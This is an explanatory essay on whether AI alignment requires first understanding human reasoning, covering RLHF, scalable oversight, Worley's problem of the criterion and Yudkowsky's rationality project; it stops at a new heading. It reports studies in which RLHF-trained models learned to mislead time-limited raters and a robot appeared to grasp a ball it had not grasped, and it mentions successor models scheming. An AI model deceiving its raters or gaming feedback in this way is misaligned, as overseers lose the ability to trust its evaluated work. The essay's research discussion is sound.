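# Whether AI Safety Requires First Understanding Human Reasoning and Self-Knowledge

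## The claim, what it could mean and the argument for it

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people want or would approve of. Some writers hold that solving it requires first understanding how people reason, form beliefs, make mistakes and gain self-knowledge. Opponents of this priority claim treat alignment as a technical problem like others and see no reason to wait for philosophy or psychology before working on it.

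The two sides disagree about cases like this one. A company pays a woman to rate answers from an AI system. Her screen shows a question about a long story, two possible answers, and the system's argument for one of them. She has three minutes, which is too little time to read the story properly. The argument convinces her, and she approves the answer. Her approval might be evidence that the answer is correct, or only that she believed it or that the argument read well.

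Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, put 35 people in roughly that position, with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a three-minute limit. They compared a language model before and after training it to get high scores from a learned imitation of human ratings. The training raised the raters' approval by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on which set of ratings was imitated, but barely changed how often the model was right. On questions that both versions of the model got wrong, raters accepted the wrong answer 41.0% of the time before the training and 65.1% after it; with the other set of ratings, the figures were 46.7% and 70.2%. These percentages are a poor guide to current systems, because the model was small, newer ones have long surpassed it, and three minutes is a harsh limit. Still, the raters' approval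 became a worse sign of correctness even though they earned more for correct verdicts.

### Alignment, RLHF and scalable oversight

People have trouble writing down what they want in a form that a machine can follow. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a programmer who rewarded a robot vacuum cleaner for speed and penalised it when its front bumper hit something, so it drove backwards. Many researchers therefore try to have machines learn what people want from examples. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) points out that this requires a definition of human values and data that matches it, as well as a good learning algorithm.

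Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of doing this, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers of AI models depend on it heavily. Developers begin with a model that has learned to predict text and can do little except continue documents. People compare pairs of its outputs and pick the better one. The developers train a second model to predict those choices, and then adjust the first model until its outputs score highly with the second. For the middle step they commonly give each answer a hidden score r and take the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B to be

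1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If A and B have equal scores, the chance that the rater prefers A is one half, and it approaches one as A's score rises above B's. The formula has no term for what the rater knows, how long she had, or whether A merely looks better.

RLHF works only as well as its raters judge, which becomes a problem when AI systems produce work that raters cannot assess. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the example of judges who cannot tell whether code will run by reading it. Scalable oversight methods aim to give correct training signals on such tasks. Most of them break a hard question into easier ones that people can answer. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The judge no longer has to find the answer unaided, but she must still recognise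 the better argument.

### Where human knowledge and belief come in

A person's epistemic state toward a proposition is whether they know it, believe it, doubt it or are unaware of it. Epistemic states come up in four places in AI safety work, and an argument that works for one place may fail for the others.

Researchers have to reason well themselves. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, ask how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to whether its successor is scheming (hiding aims of its own). If the person who decides this misjudges the experiment, any safety assessment that rests on it may be worthless. Philosophical scepticism is more relevant here than in the other cases. Safety researchers, like everyone else, face the problem of the criterion, which is that recognising truths seems to require a criterion of truth, while trusting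 that criterion seems to require already knowing some truths.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) lists three obstacles to learning people's wishes for an AI system by asking them. A person may see only part of what the system did. She may lack the competence to tell whether it did what she cares about, just as a layman cannot say whether a proof is correct. Or she may lack full access to her own values, and so be unable to express them as an explicit number even when she understands everything she sees. The last obstacle is a lack of self-knowledge, and more information about the AI system would not remove it.

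The people who judge AI outputs may also be the people whose preferences the AI is meant to follow, but as raters they need to be accurate. Whether a program runs does not depend on what the rater wants, so the developer needs her judgment of it to be correct, not just sincere.

Finally, people apply the concepts of knowledge and belief to AI systems. Irving and Askell warn that a system trained on human answers might have no notion of truth apart from what people say is best. If so, a researcher who reports that a model "knew" its answer was false needs to explain what "knew" means, and a developer who wants an honest model needs the same explanation.

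### What "understanding" and "first" could mean

Understanding human reasoning can mean several things, and it is possible to have one without the others. A philosopher may want an analysis of what it is to know something, or to be wrong about one's own wishes. Computer scientists tend to want a formal theory in which beliefs and values are quantities, so that they can prove what an observer could infer about them. Psychologists measure how often people err, under what conditions and in which direction. Understanding can also be the practical skill of judging well. Irving and Askell note that brief training in probability still improved forecasters' results one or two years later. A teacher can give such training without any view on the nature of knowledge. Similarly, a laboratory could have excellent statistics on its raters' mistakes without a theory of belief, and someone who devised a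 flawless theory might still be very bad at rating.

"First" is just as vague. On the strictest reading, alignment cannot succeed until someone has a complete account of human reasoning and self-knowledge. Mitchell takes this position on intelligence, a related subject. She writes in Quanta Magazine that human goals seem tied to intelligence, culture and a sense of self, and that until scientists know how separable these are, "we cannot even define the problem, much less find a solution". This is hard to reconcile with what RLHF has already achieved. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* credits it with producing responses that users prefer and reducing harmful outputs. Nobody had worked out the nature of intelligence beforehand. Mitchell could fairly reply that pleasing users is a modest part of alignment.

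On a looser reading, the account and the methods develop together. The history of the thermometer is the standard example. Finding out which thermometer is accurate seems to require a theory of temperature, but applying the theory requires a thermometer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, which follows the philosopher Hasok Chang, people began with rough judgements of hot and cold and built crude instruments that corrected those judgements. Better instruments then allowed sharper tests of theory, and better theory allowed more stable instruments. Nobody had to wait for a finished theory before building thermometers. The parallel with alignment is good but incomplete, because a column of mercury does not change in response to the person reading it, whereas RLHF pushes a model towards whatever its raters approve, even when they are mistaken.

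On the weakest reading, the claim is only that studying people is useful for AI safety. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that the cognitive and social sciences have "a major part to play" in alignment, and call for research on biased judgement, contested values, limited attention and other bottlenecks in human supervision. This is a strong case for funding psychologists, but an opponent of the priority claim can accept all of it, since it doesn't imply that technical work should wait.

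### The argument in four premises

The case for the strict reading runs as follows.

1. Every alignment method takes something from people: a goal inferred from what they do, a report or a verdict, and in addition the researchers' own judgement that the method worked.
2. Each of these is evidence only in the light of some account of how people form beliefs and err.
3. No adequate account exists.
4. Nobody can trust a method until an adequate account exists.

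If all four hold, nobody can yet trust any alignment method, and the account has to come first.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement", and Voudouris and colleagues find such judgement at every stage of alignment training, from choosing data to auditing the finished system. Developers can replace many ratings with a written list of principles for an AI system to apply, but people write the list, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) observes that this only moves the problem into the specification. Mathematical proof also depends on people, since somebody has to state the property to prove. The same paper cites a result that checking even simple properties of one class of neural networks is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the memory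 needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. But the premise is hard to deny partly because it claims so little. A method that needs people only to confirm that a program passed its tests also satisfies it, and relying on people for that is much less worrying than relying on them to judge an essay.

The best illustration of premise 2 is an early experiment that Lang and Forré recount. Raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters believed it had grasped the ball and rated the behaviour highly. Lang and Forré express this mistake in a formula. The true value of a behaviour is a sum over its features, where each term is how strongly the feature is present times how much the person values it. Her feedback is the same sum, except that it uses how strongly she *believes* each feature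 to be present. Suppose she values a grasp at 1 and a hand in front of a ball at 0. When she mistakes the second for the first, the true value is 0 but her feedback is 1. If a developer credits that 1 to the actual behaviour, the robot will learn to hover in front of balls. A developer who knows what she believed can instead credit it to grasping, and so still learn what she wants from her mistaken rating.

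Philosophers of measurement hold much the same view of instruments in general. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls model-based accounts, a reading yields a result only together with a model of the measuring process, and the same reading can support different results under different models. Similarly, a statistical model can fit people's answers to a psychological questionnaire very well without establishing what the questionnaire measures. A developer whose model predicts ratings accurately likewise has not yet learned whether the ratings track correctness, confidence or style.

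How convincing premise 3 is depends on what "adequate" means. Psychologists have studied errors of judgement for decades, but in a workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write that hardly anyone has applied this work to people evaluating open-ended text. They list "What do human feedback signals actually measure?" as an open question. Some results suggest that existing knowledge falls short in practice. Shi and colleagues gave raters a list of candidate answers from an AI model, with reasons. They shuffled the list and hid the model's confidence, because ranking and displayed confidence can lead people to defer. Panels of three raters were right on 62.5% of all questions without the help and 61.7% with it. But on the questions the model itself got wrong, where oversight is most needed, the panels' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.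 The comparison was observational, so the help may not explain the whole drop, but the researchers knew the literature on deference and guarded against it, and they still got a bad result.

Opponents of the priority claim can grant most of this, but they reject premise 4. Taken strictly, the premise is self-defeating, because the account of human reasoning would itself be a product of human reasoning. By premise 2, people would need a further account before they could trust it, and so on without end. Anyone who wants to keep premise 4 has to settle for an account that is good enough, and the dispute is then about how good it must be.

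A partial account of human reasoning may be enough. Lang and Forré concede that nobody can list all the features a person has in mind when she judges. They prove that a rougher model of her beliefs can replace the true one, provided that it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows and leaves no ambiguity about her values. They also suggest adapting large AI models to supply the rougher model, so that the account would come from data instead of from a theorist. They report no experiment on real raters.

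Or the account may be implicit. Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, notes that RLHF already assumes a shared human intuition that developers can recover statistically by asking raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one rater to the next, and recommends handling this with statistical models that include hidden variables. On this view alignment is ordinary empirical work. The forum essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* calls it "an ML problem" and expects researchers to do real science on it as models improve. A few people are more confident still. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough, a view that Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports and disputes.

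An implicit account can be wrong without anybody noticing. The formula for comparing answers A and B treats a rater's mistakes as random, so that more ratings will average them out. But the mistakes that Wen and colleagues recorded leaned towards approval, and a developer who collects more ratings of that kind only estimates the wrong quantity more precisely. The same experiment also supports the other side, because the researchers discovered the problem without a theory of belief. They counted the mistakes using an answer key that several readers without a time limit had agreed on. Where such a key exists, checking against it can achieve much of what, according to premise 4, requires an account of human reasoning.

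Premise 4 is strongest for questions with no answer key. Bowkis and colleagues describe "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They find many of these tasks in alignment research. Joe Carlsmith likewise judges in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that humans have a worse record on the philosophical parts of the field than on ordinary science. Defenders of the priority claim therefore do best to concede the easy cases and argue that success on questions with known answers is no guide to success on questions without them. Opponents have to show that it is a guide, or find methods that rarely need anyone to answer questions without known answers.

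## Whether safety researchers need an answer to scepticism about knowledge

Philosophers have known since antiquity about the kind of regress that defeated the strict version of premise 4. In a paper about the assumptions alignment researchers should make and in a book, *Fundamental Uncertainty* (2026), Gordon Seidoh Worley has argued that this regress matters for AI safety. If he is right, safety researchers need to understand a problem about knowledge in general, as well as whatever they need to know about raters.

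### The problem of the criterion

*The Problem of the Criterion* (Worley, 2021) begins with someone measuring a sandwich to check that it is exactly three inches tall, as her definition of that type of sandwich requires. She can then ask how she knows that her ruler is accurate and that her eyes and brain read it correctly. If she answers with another check, she can ask the same about that check.

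The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who revived interest in the problem in the twentieth century, put it as two questions: what do we know, and how do we decide whether we know? We seem to need an answer to each question before we can answer the other.

Chisholm saw three possible responses. A particularist begins with examples of things she takes herself to know, such as that she is holding a ruler, and works out her criteria for knowledge from them. A methodist begins with a criterion, such as that knowledge must come through the senses, and counts whatever meets it as knowledge. A sceptic thinks neither starting point is justified and concludes that we know nothing.

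All three positions rest on assumptions. The particularist assumes her examples of knowledge and the methodist assumes her criterion for it, which is why Worley, following Chisholm, treats methodism as particularism about a single item. The sceptic needs some reason to prefer scepticism. TAG, a commenter on Worley's essay, pointed out that she also contradicts herself if she claims it is true that nothing is true. Chisholm favoured particularism. In Worley's paraphrase, its main merit is that we know things even though the problem exists.

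Ludwig Wittgenstein's notion of hinge propositions makes particularism easier to accept. A person can doubt one thing only while taking others for granted, just as a door turns only if its hinges stay in place. Someone who doubts her ruler's accuracy, for example, does not at the same time doubt that rulers in general keep their length. Worley likens hinges to the axioms of a formal system, but mathematicians can choose their axioms, whereas Wittgenstein had in mind propositions that hardly anyone thinks of choosing, such as that the earth existed long before they were born. The difference matters because Worley wants researchers to choose their hinges.

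Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, argued in reply to Worley that part of the problem is a contradiction. People want every belief to have a justification, but they also want no chain of justifications to run in a circle or go on for ever. If you trace a belief back through its justifications, you will either reach a belief that has none, return to one you have already visited, or, if there are infinitely many beliefs, possibly never finish. So no set of beliefs can satisfy all these demands. A person who discovers this has learned that she was asking for too much, which is less alarming than learning that knowledge is impossible.

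Demski also complains that the name covers several problems. People use it for the questions of how to answer a sceptic, how to end the regress, how humans in fact come to know things, and how they ought to form beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which he quotes, allows that there may be only a set of related problems. A proof that one of them is insoluble would not show that the others are. A psychologist can study how raters come to believe their verdicts without first refuting a sceptic.

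### Choosing assumptions by the cost of being wrong

Worley (2018, revised 2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, accepts that the problem probably has no complete solution and asks what to do about it. The paper concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person or greater ones. He expects AGI to bring either enormous benefits or an existential catastrophe, with little in between. Accepting an alignment scheme that will fail (a false positive) may therefore lead to catastrophe, while rejecting one that would have worked (a false negative) only delays the benefits. Other things being equal, researchers should tolerate more false negatives to get fewer false positives.

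The paper has no formula for this, but the trade-off is easy to write down. Let p be the probability that the scheme works, L the loss if people use it and it fails, and D the loss if they reject it although it would have worked. Using the scheme has an expected loss of (1 − p)L and rejecting it an expected loss of pD, so she should use it only if

p > L / (L + D).

If catastrophe is 999 times as bad as delay, she needs to be 99.9% confident. The threshold stays below 100% for any finite ratio, so Worley's asymmetry requires very strong evidence but not certainty.

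It also depends on what happens after a rejection. Worley assumes that the world just waits longer for safe AGI. But if several companies are building similar systems and one rejects a workable scheme, a competitor with a worse scheme may build AGI instead. D is then much larger and the threshold lower. The asymmetry remains, but researchers cannot determine its size only from how bad extinction would be.

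Worley argues that researchers should remove assumptions where they can. A scheme that works only if ten independent assumptions all hold, each with a probability of 95%, has about a 60% chance of success; with five such assumptions, the chance is 77%. Researchers cannot remove every assumption, partly because complete proofs can take too long to find and partly because of the problem of the criterion. Worley says nobody can adequately assess how likely the remaining assumptions are to be true. He proposes choosing among them by asking which would do the least harm if false.

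Worley's main example is whether there are moral facts, meaning moral claims that are true regardless of what anyone thinks. An AI system that serves many people must settle conflicts between their values. According to a formal result that Worley cites, it also needs a normative assumption to infer those values from behaviour. He compares three assumptions that designers could build in: moral realism (there are moral facts), anti-realism (there are none) and moral scepticism (we do not know whether there are any).

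Suppose there are no moral facts, but a realist AI believes that the Golden Rule, "do unto others as you would have them do unto you", is one. Alice wants to eat cake and wants nobody else to eat it. Bob feels the same about pie. Alice likes cake better than pie and Bob likes pie better than cake, so the obvious solution is to give her the cake and him the pie. But the AI expects people's preferences to be incomplete and inconsistent, and corrects them until they fit the Golden Rule. Since Alice prefers that others go without cake, it concludes that she must not really want cake. By the same reasoning, it concludes that Bob does not want pie. Both end up worse off than if the AI had not believed in the Golden Rule.

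Now suppose that the Golden Rule is a moral fact and the AI is an anti-realist. Its designers have told it to adopt any value that everyone shares, and Alice and Bob, the only people in this world, both value fairness. Alice wants pie and Bob wants cake. Fairness permits the AI to let both of them eat both desserts or to let neither of them eat either. According to Worley, the AI obeys the Golden Rule if it forbids the desserts and breaks it if it allows them, but the AI cannot tell the difference. It will sometimes miss what matters, though less badly than the realist AI did, because the moral fact still influences it indirectly through Alice and Bob's values.

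A sceptical AI would also begin with fairness, but it would keep looking for moral facts. If the Golden Rule is a fact, the AI may discover it and improve, and if there are no moral facts, it will not have forced an imaginary one on anybody. Worley therefore recommends that researchers assume moral scepticism and build it into their systems.

The story supports a more modest conclusion. The realist AI does harm because it is certain of one particular rule. A realist AI that was unsure what the moral facts were could also start with fairness and watch what happened. The sceptical AI is only as safe as its way of changing its mind. Worley grants that once it accepts the Golden Rule, it may act against what Alice and Bob seem to want. If a bad argument persuaded it to accept the rule, it would take away the cake and pie just as the realist AI did. Whichever of the three assumptions designers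 make, they need to know what should count as evidence for a moral claim and how much evidence should justify overriding people.

### Minds and Goodhart's curse

Worley's other example is whether AGI will have a mind, by which he means consciousness. Researchers can influence any system by changing its algorithms or shaping its behaviour. If the system is conscious, he thinks, they can also use "philosophical" methods, which engage with how it understands the world and what it values. These methods will probably fail if the system has no mind, whereas the first two should work either way. By the rule about false positives, researchers should therefore assume that AGI has no mind.

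Worley then reverses that conclusion because of Goodhart's curse, which combines two effects. The first, Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In French-colonial Hanoi the authorities paid for rat tails to get rid of rats, so rat catchers cut off the tails and let the animals go to breed. The second, the optimiser's curse, is that whoever picks the best-looking of several options will on average be disappointed. Say two schemes are each worth 0, and a researcher's estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. Three times out of four, at least one estimate is +1, so the estimate for the scheme she picks averages 0.5, although its true value is 0. With ten schemes, that average rises to almost 1.

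People who adjust an algorithm keep the changes that make the system look aligned. A system that infers values from behaviour keeps the model that fits best. Worley argues that both methods will therefore drift away from what people value, so that attempts to align a mindless AGI will reliably fail. He concludes that researchers should accept the greater risk of false positives and design for conscious AGI.

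This conclusion is hasty. Because of the optimiser's curse, the researcher should expect her chosen scheme to do less well than she estimated. That doesn't mean she chose a bad scheme, and if her estimates contain any information, her choice will tend to be better than a random one. Philosophical methods are also subject to the curse, since somebody has to judge whether the conversation with the machine has worked, and will prefer whatever looks like success. Nor do these methods clearly require the machine to be conscious. Developers already give language models written principles to apply, without first having to establish that the models have experiences.

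The reversal also shows that the rule about false positives settles little by itself. Worley follows it in the moral case but overrides it in the case of minds, because he believes that one option has hardly any chance of success. That is a judgement about likelihood, which he said nobody could adequately assess for assumptions of this kind. Judging likelihood is still sensible, because researchers do have evidence about how well algorithmic and behavioural methods work. For example, raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment approved more answers although the model was hardly more often right.

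### From the paper to *Fundamental Uncertainty*

Worley's book appeared in print on 15 May 2026. Worley, in *Fundamental Uncertainty $2,000 Essay Contest*, then offered prizes for essays about it and said he would welcome a critique that convinced him that its thesis was wrong. The thesis has four steps:

1. Our knowledge of the truth is fundamentally uncertain, because the problem of the criterion makes it circular.
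2. We manage by making practical assumptions, which lead us to believe claims that help us achieve our goals.
3. The truth that we can know therefore depends on what we care about.
4. This has far-reaching implications for many of the world's hardest problems.

The eighth chapter applies the thesis to political conflict over definitions, moral disagreement, the loss of meaning in modern life, metaphysics and the danger from advanced AI. According to Krym (2026), in a review also titled *Fundamental Uncertainty*, Worley holds there that such problems cannot be solved unless people understand uncertainty. This is a version of the priority claim in which people must first understand knowledge in general, rather than how people reason.

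The argument about AI again relies on Goodhart's curse. Any measure of what people value is knowledge, so by step 1 nobody can be sure that it is exact. If it is slightly wrong, a sufficiently powerful optimiser will widen the gap between the measure and the real goal. Krym draws the lesson that people should not overconfidently commit to a mistaken theory of alignment. His summary also contains a second lesson, that a superintelligent system may itself fall victim to the curse unless it understands how fragile human values are. Researchers could learn the first lesson by reading about it, but the second would require them to build that understanding into a machine, and they cannot learn how to do so from the problem of the criterion.

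Reviewers accepted the early steps more readily than the later ones. Krym mostly agrees with steps 1 and 2 but rejects step 3. He says that what people find out depends on where they direct their efforts, but it does not follow that the truth depends on what they care about. A laboratory that tests its models only for coding mistakes will learn little about deception, but its interests do not determine whether its models deceive anyone. TAG (2026), in *Review of Fundamental Uncertainty*, similarly argues that step 3 is hard to establish if truth means agreement with reality and is kept separate from usefulness. TAG also warns readers against thinking that they can make something true by believing it.

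The argument about measurement also has a gap, because Step 1 applies equally to measures with harmless errors and measures with dangerous ones. A thermostat's thermometer is never perfectly accurate, but the result is only a room that is half a degree too warm. In Hanoi the error was ruinous because the rat catchers could produce tails without killing rats. An error in a measure is dangerous if the optimiser can raise the measure in ways that do nothing for the goal, and if the damage grows as the optimiser gets stronger. Both conditions may well hold for advanced AI, but researchers have to check them for each measure and system.

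### Whether anyone needed certainty

Many philosophers and most statisticians would say that the sceptic's demand is misplaced. Fallibilists hold that a person can know something without ruling out every possibility of error. Bayesians treat beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in, so they are used to uncertainty. Demski told Worley that for Bayesians it would be fine if nothing were known for certain, and that the sceptic's version of the problem looks irrelevant to them. Lacking a justification doesn't take away anyone's knowledge either, since "you are already whatever sort of machine you are" and you carry on as before.

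Worley replied that Bayesians do accept uncertainty but mostly don't know why it is unavoidable. Later in the exchange he admitted that when he wrote the essay he could not see how to know things without being able to justify them formally, and that he now thought it possible. This is a large concession, because the problem gets much of its force from the idea that an unjustified belief cannot be knowledge.

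Krym adds that evidence can overwhelm differences in starting assumptions. In his example, Ann and Ben don't know whether a coin is fair or biased to land heads 70% of the time. Ann gives the bias a 1% probability, and Ben gives it 99%. They toss the coin 100 times and get 70 heads, a result about 3,700 times as probable if the coin is biased as if it is fair. Ann's confidence in the bias rises from 1% to 97%, and Ben's rises above 99.999%. They began almost as far apart as possible and now agree for all practical purposes, although neither has justified a starting point.

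TAG doubts that this helps people much outside such examples. People may run out of evidence before they agree, and a person can only weigh the hypotheses she has thought of. Bob may have a better one that Alice has never considered. This reservation is serious for alignment. Researchers can repeat tests on today's models, much as they can repeat coin tosses, but they would like to know how a future system will behave in situations nobody has tested, and they may not have thought of how it will fail. Krym grants that a real reasoner must always allow for a hypothesis that her search was too narrow to find, and that his framework cannot explain moral disagreements that come from incompatible values.

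One later form of the old problem can be stated precisely, and it concerns AI systems as much as people. *Fundamental Uncertainty* describes an ideal reasoner called Grace, who wants to replace her formal system with a more powerful one, but only with a proof that the new system is sound. Löb's theorem rules this out. It states that if a formal system of the relevant kind can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can already prove P. A system that could prove this for every P would therefore prove everything, including falsehoods. Grace can prove the soundness only of weaker systems, which are no use to her. An AI that rewrites itself and insists on proof that its successor is trustworthy would face the same obstacle. Demski thinks the difficulty largely disappears if the agent accepts a high probability instead, because Löb's theorem has no counterpart for probabilities. Krym thinks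 the only remaining doubt is whether basic axioms, such as those of arithmetic, are consistent. On either view, the remedy is to stop demanding proof, which does not require an answer to the sceptic.

Pragmatists go further and deny that there was ever a circle. In a comment on Worley's essay, the user clone of saturn wrote that nobody hands us an empty box labelled "truth" that we must fill before we can think. He said he had developed the word as he grew up, to make sense of the world and to communicate, and he asked what was wrong with doing something without a justification. Worley replied that the same problem arises if we speak of knowledge, belief or prediction instead of truth. TAG thought that clone of saturn had found a way to live with the problem but had not shown that it didn't exist.

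Worley calls himself a pragmatist of sorts and places Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, in the same camp. Demski reads Yudkowsky differently. In the passages Demski quotes, Yudkowsky never stops questioning his own ways of reasoning. He examines them with the mind he has, since he has no other, and changes any he finds faulty. TAG objects that a person's best methods may still not be good enough.

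TAG's stronger objection is that pragmatism works only where success is visible. If you predict that a bridge will stand and it does, you have evidence that your methods work without any philosophical justification, but "not everything has a clear winning condition". Many questions in alignment research lack one too. A researcher can check whether a program passes its tests, but it is harder to check whether an argument that a future system will stay honest is a good one, and she may learn the answer too late to use it. So the pragmatist reply is strongest for the tasks that opponents of the priority claim already handle well, and weakest for the fuzzy, hard-to-supervise tasks on which its defenders base their case.

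This is still no argument for solving the problem of the criterion, because the researcher lacks feedback and an answer to the ancient sceptic would not provide any.

### Whether shared goals need a shared epistemology

Roman Leventov makes a related but more demanding claim. He holds that aligning an AI system's goals with people's is futile unless the system and people are also aligned in epistemology (standards for what counts as knowledge), ethics and science.

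This argument has some merit. A doctor who believes that bleeding cures fever may fully share his patient's goal and still kill her. An AI with the right goals and badly mistaken ideas about evidence could do the same on a larger scale. People also express goals in terms such as "healthy" or "fair", and two parties who apply these terms differently may discover only later that they never had the same goal. TAG, arguing with Demski in the comments on Worley's essay, says that agents who disagree fundamentally about the nature of truth and evidence will not converge in any finite time, even if they have the same information.

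"Futile" is still too strong. The patient needs a doctor who is right about fever, but the two can disagree about the foundations of mathematics or the existence of God without harm to her. People with incompatible philosophies build bridges and run hospitals together. How much agreement is enough depends on the task. A system that governs a country may require a great deal, while one that books trains may require very little.

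A further difficulty with requiring a shared epistemology for success is that people do not share one themselves. In his review, TAG observes that it takes an epistemology to decide an epistemological question, so people have no neutral way to choose one to share with machines. A shared epistemology could also be wrong. An AI that reasoned exactly as its overseers do would repeat their mistakes, and the overseers would be poorly placed to notice. Agreement is less useful to them than a way to find out when either side is wrong. Wei Dai's call for work on metaphilosophy, the study of how people make progress on philosophical questions, comes closer to this aim than a demand for agreement does.

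Disagreements about ethics may also be easier to resolve than the claim implies. Jimmy (2026), in *The Uncertainty That Matters Isn't Fundamental*, which won Worley's contest, argues that values rest on predictions that people can test. If one community puts truth before compassion and another does the reverse, each can see how both fare, and this may change minds that argument could not. He surely overstates this, because two people can agree on every consequence of a policy and still weigh the consequences differently. But where he is right, two parties can come to share values they did not share at the start.

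### What a researcher would do differently

If the problem of the criterion has no solution, then either safe AI does not require one or safe AI is impossible. Worley asks researchers to be aware of the problem, not to solve it, so his case depends on what that awareness would change.

Jimmy thinks fundamental uncertainty can change nothing and that there is no reason to care about it, because it is by definition the part of uncertainty that nobody can reduce. He argues that the idea can't help researchers decide which questions to leave alone either, because they can never be sure that a given doubt is irreducible. He fears that people will use the idea as an excuse to stop looking for answers. A reader replied in the comments that we can at least change our attitude and do the same things with less confidence.

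Lowering confidence helps a researcher decide only if it affects some claims more than others. Imagine that she gives one alignment scheme a 90% chance of working and another 60%. To allow for fundamental uncertainty, she multiplies both figures by 0.95, which gives 85.5% and 57%. She still prefers the same scheme. If she also requires 99% confidence before anyone uses a scheme, none can ever qualify, because the discount caps her confidence at 95%. Doubting everything equally therefore either leaves her decisions unchanged or stops her from acting at all. TAG points out in a review that uncertainty is very unevenly distributed, because predictions are easier to confirm than claims about underlying mechanisms, and both are easier to confirm than ethical claims. A researcher can therefore trust a measured error rate more than an explanation of why the errors occur, and trust either more than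 a theory of what people ought to want. She learns this ranking from the track records of such claims, not from the problem of the criterion.

Worley's paper encourages good habits. A researcher who followed it would list her scheme's assumptions, remove those she could, and ask what would happen if each of the others were false. She would also demand more evidence before taking an irreversible step. But engineers already build simple systems because these fail less often, and the security mindset, which Worley takes from Yudkowsky and Yudkowsky from the security expert Bruce Schneier, means expecting that an adversary is looking for the flaw. Neither practice came from ancient scepticism. Awareness of the sceptical problem does not give researchers a method, but it may motivate some people to adopt such habits, especially those inclined to think that a clever enough formal method would make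 them certain.

Worley now seems to agree with much of this. In *Winners of the Fundamental Uncertainty Essay Contest*, Worley (2026) wrote that Krym had not changed his mind about anything, but he gave Jimmy first prize for explaining "the same core insights" from another perspective. Replying to Jimmy's essay, he said that knowing about fundamental uncertainty keeps people like himself from imagining certainty where there is none. Beyond that, he wrote, it is "rarely load bearing on any decisions" and could be dangerous if it stops people thinking. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the world's hardest problems can't be solved until people understand fundamental uncertainty.

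## Whether better reasoning, or a theory of reasoning, has to come before technical work

Worley's advice to researchers comes down to good habits of thought, which other people have tried to teach directly. They reasoned that people who think badly will get AI safety wrong, so researchers should correct their own biases first. A different proposal is that researchers need a mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner would think, because nobody can safely build a powerful mind without knowing what good reasoning is. Eliezer Yudkowsky has championed both ideas, which is one reason people confuse them. They need separate evidence because a training course could make researchers wiser without producing a theory, and a theory of ideal reasoning might contain very little about how people think.

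### Why Yudkowsky turned to rationality

Yudkowsky spent the early 2000s trying to interest people in the danger from advanced AI, with little success. He decided that his audience lacked the background to follow him. Few of them had heard of scope insensitivity, for example, the failure to care more when more is at stake. In the standard demonstration, researchers asked people what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Someone who reasons like this about birds will probably not see why a small chance of human extinction deserves much attention. So Yudkowsky put AI aside and for two years wrote almost daily blog posts about how to think.

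Yudkowsky links biased reasoning to catastrophe in a book chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, drafted in 2006 and published in 2008. The draft (2006) begins by arguing that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, so if somebody does destroy it, the likely cause is a mistake. The published version (2008) describes people on flood plains who refuse flood insurance even at heavily subsidised prices. They seem to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. The thought of extinction also affects people's judgement. Yudkowsky remarks that people who would never hurt a child hear about a threat to the whole species and wonder aloud whether the species deserves to survive.

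The flood example applies to AI researchers as well as to the public. Someone who has seen only minor failures of AI systems may take them as a guide to how bad failures can get. The chapter explains why people neglect a danger or misjudge its size. Avoiding all these biases would help a person decide whether to work on alignment, but it would not change the technical problem she then had to solve.

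The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, grew out of the same concern. According to *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Anna Salamon, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, volunteered in 2011 to find out how to get people to think clearly about AI risk. CFAR made the connection official in late 2016, when *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* stated the aim of improving how people think, alone and together, "among the relatively small sets of people tackling existential risk". AI researchers and graduate students were first on its list of people to teach.

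A reader quoted in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* thought seminars for AI researchers were a good idea but saw little to gain from making them CFAR's whole mission, since they already took up about half of its effort. In a discussion started by Zolayvar (2016), *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, Salamon described the new purpose as "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk" but admitted that she had not worked out how to say it clearly.

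People who learn to reason well must be free to conclude that the danger from AI is small. If their teachers count it as a success when students go to work on AI risk, the teachers cannot easily tell whether they have improved the students' reasoning or only persuaded them. They need a measure of reasoning that does not depend on what the students conclude about AI.

### Whether training makes people reason better

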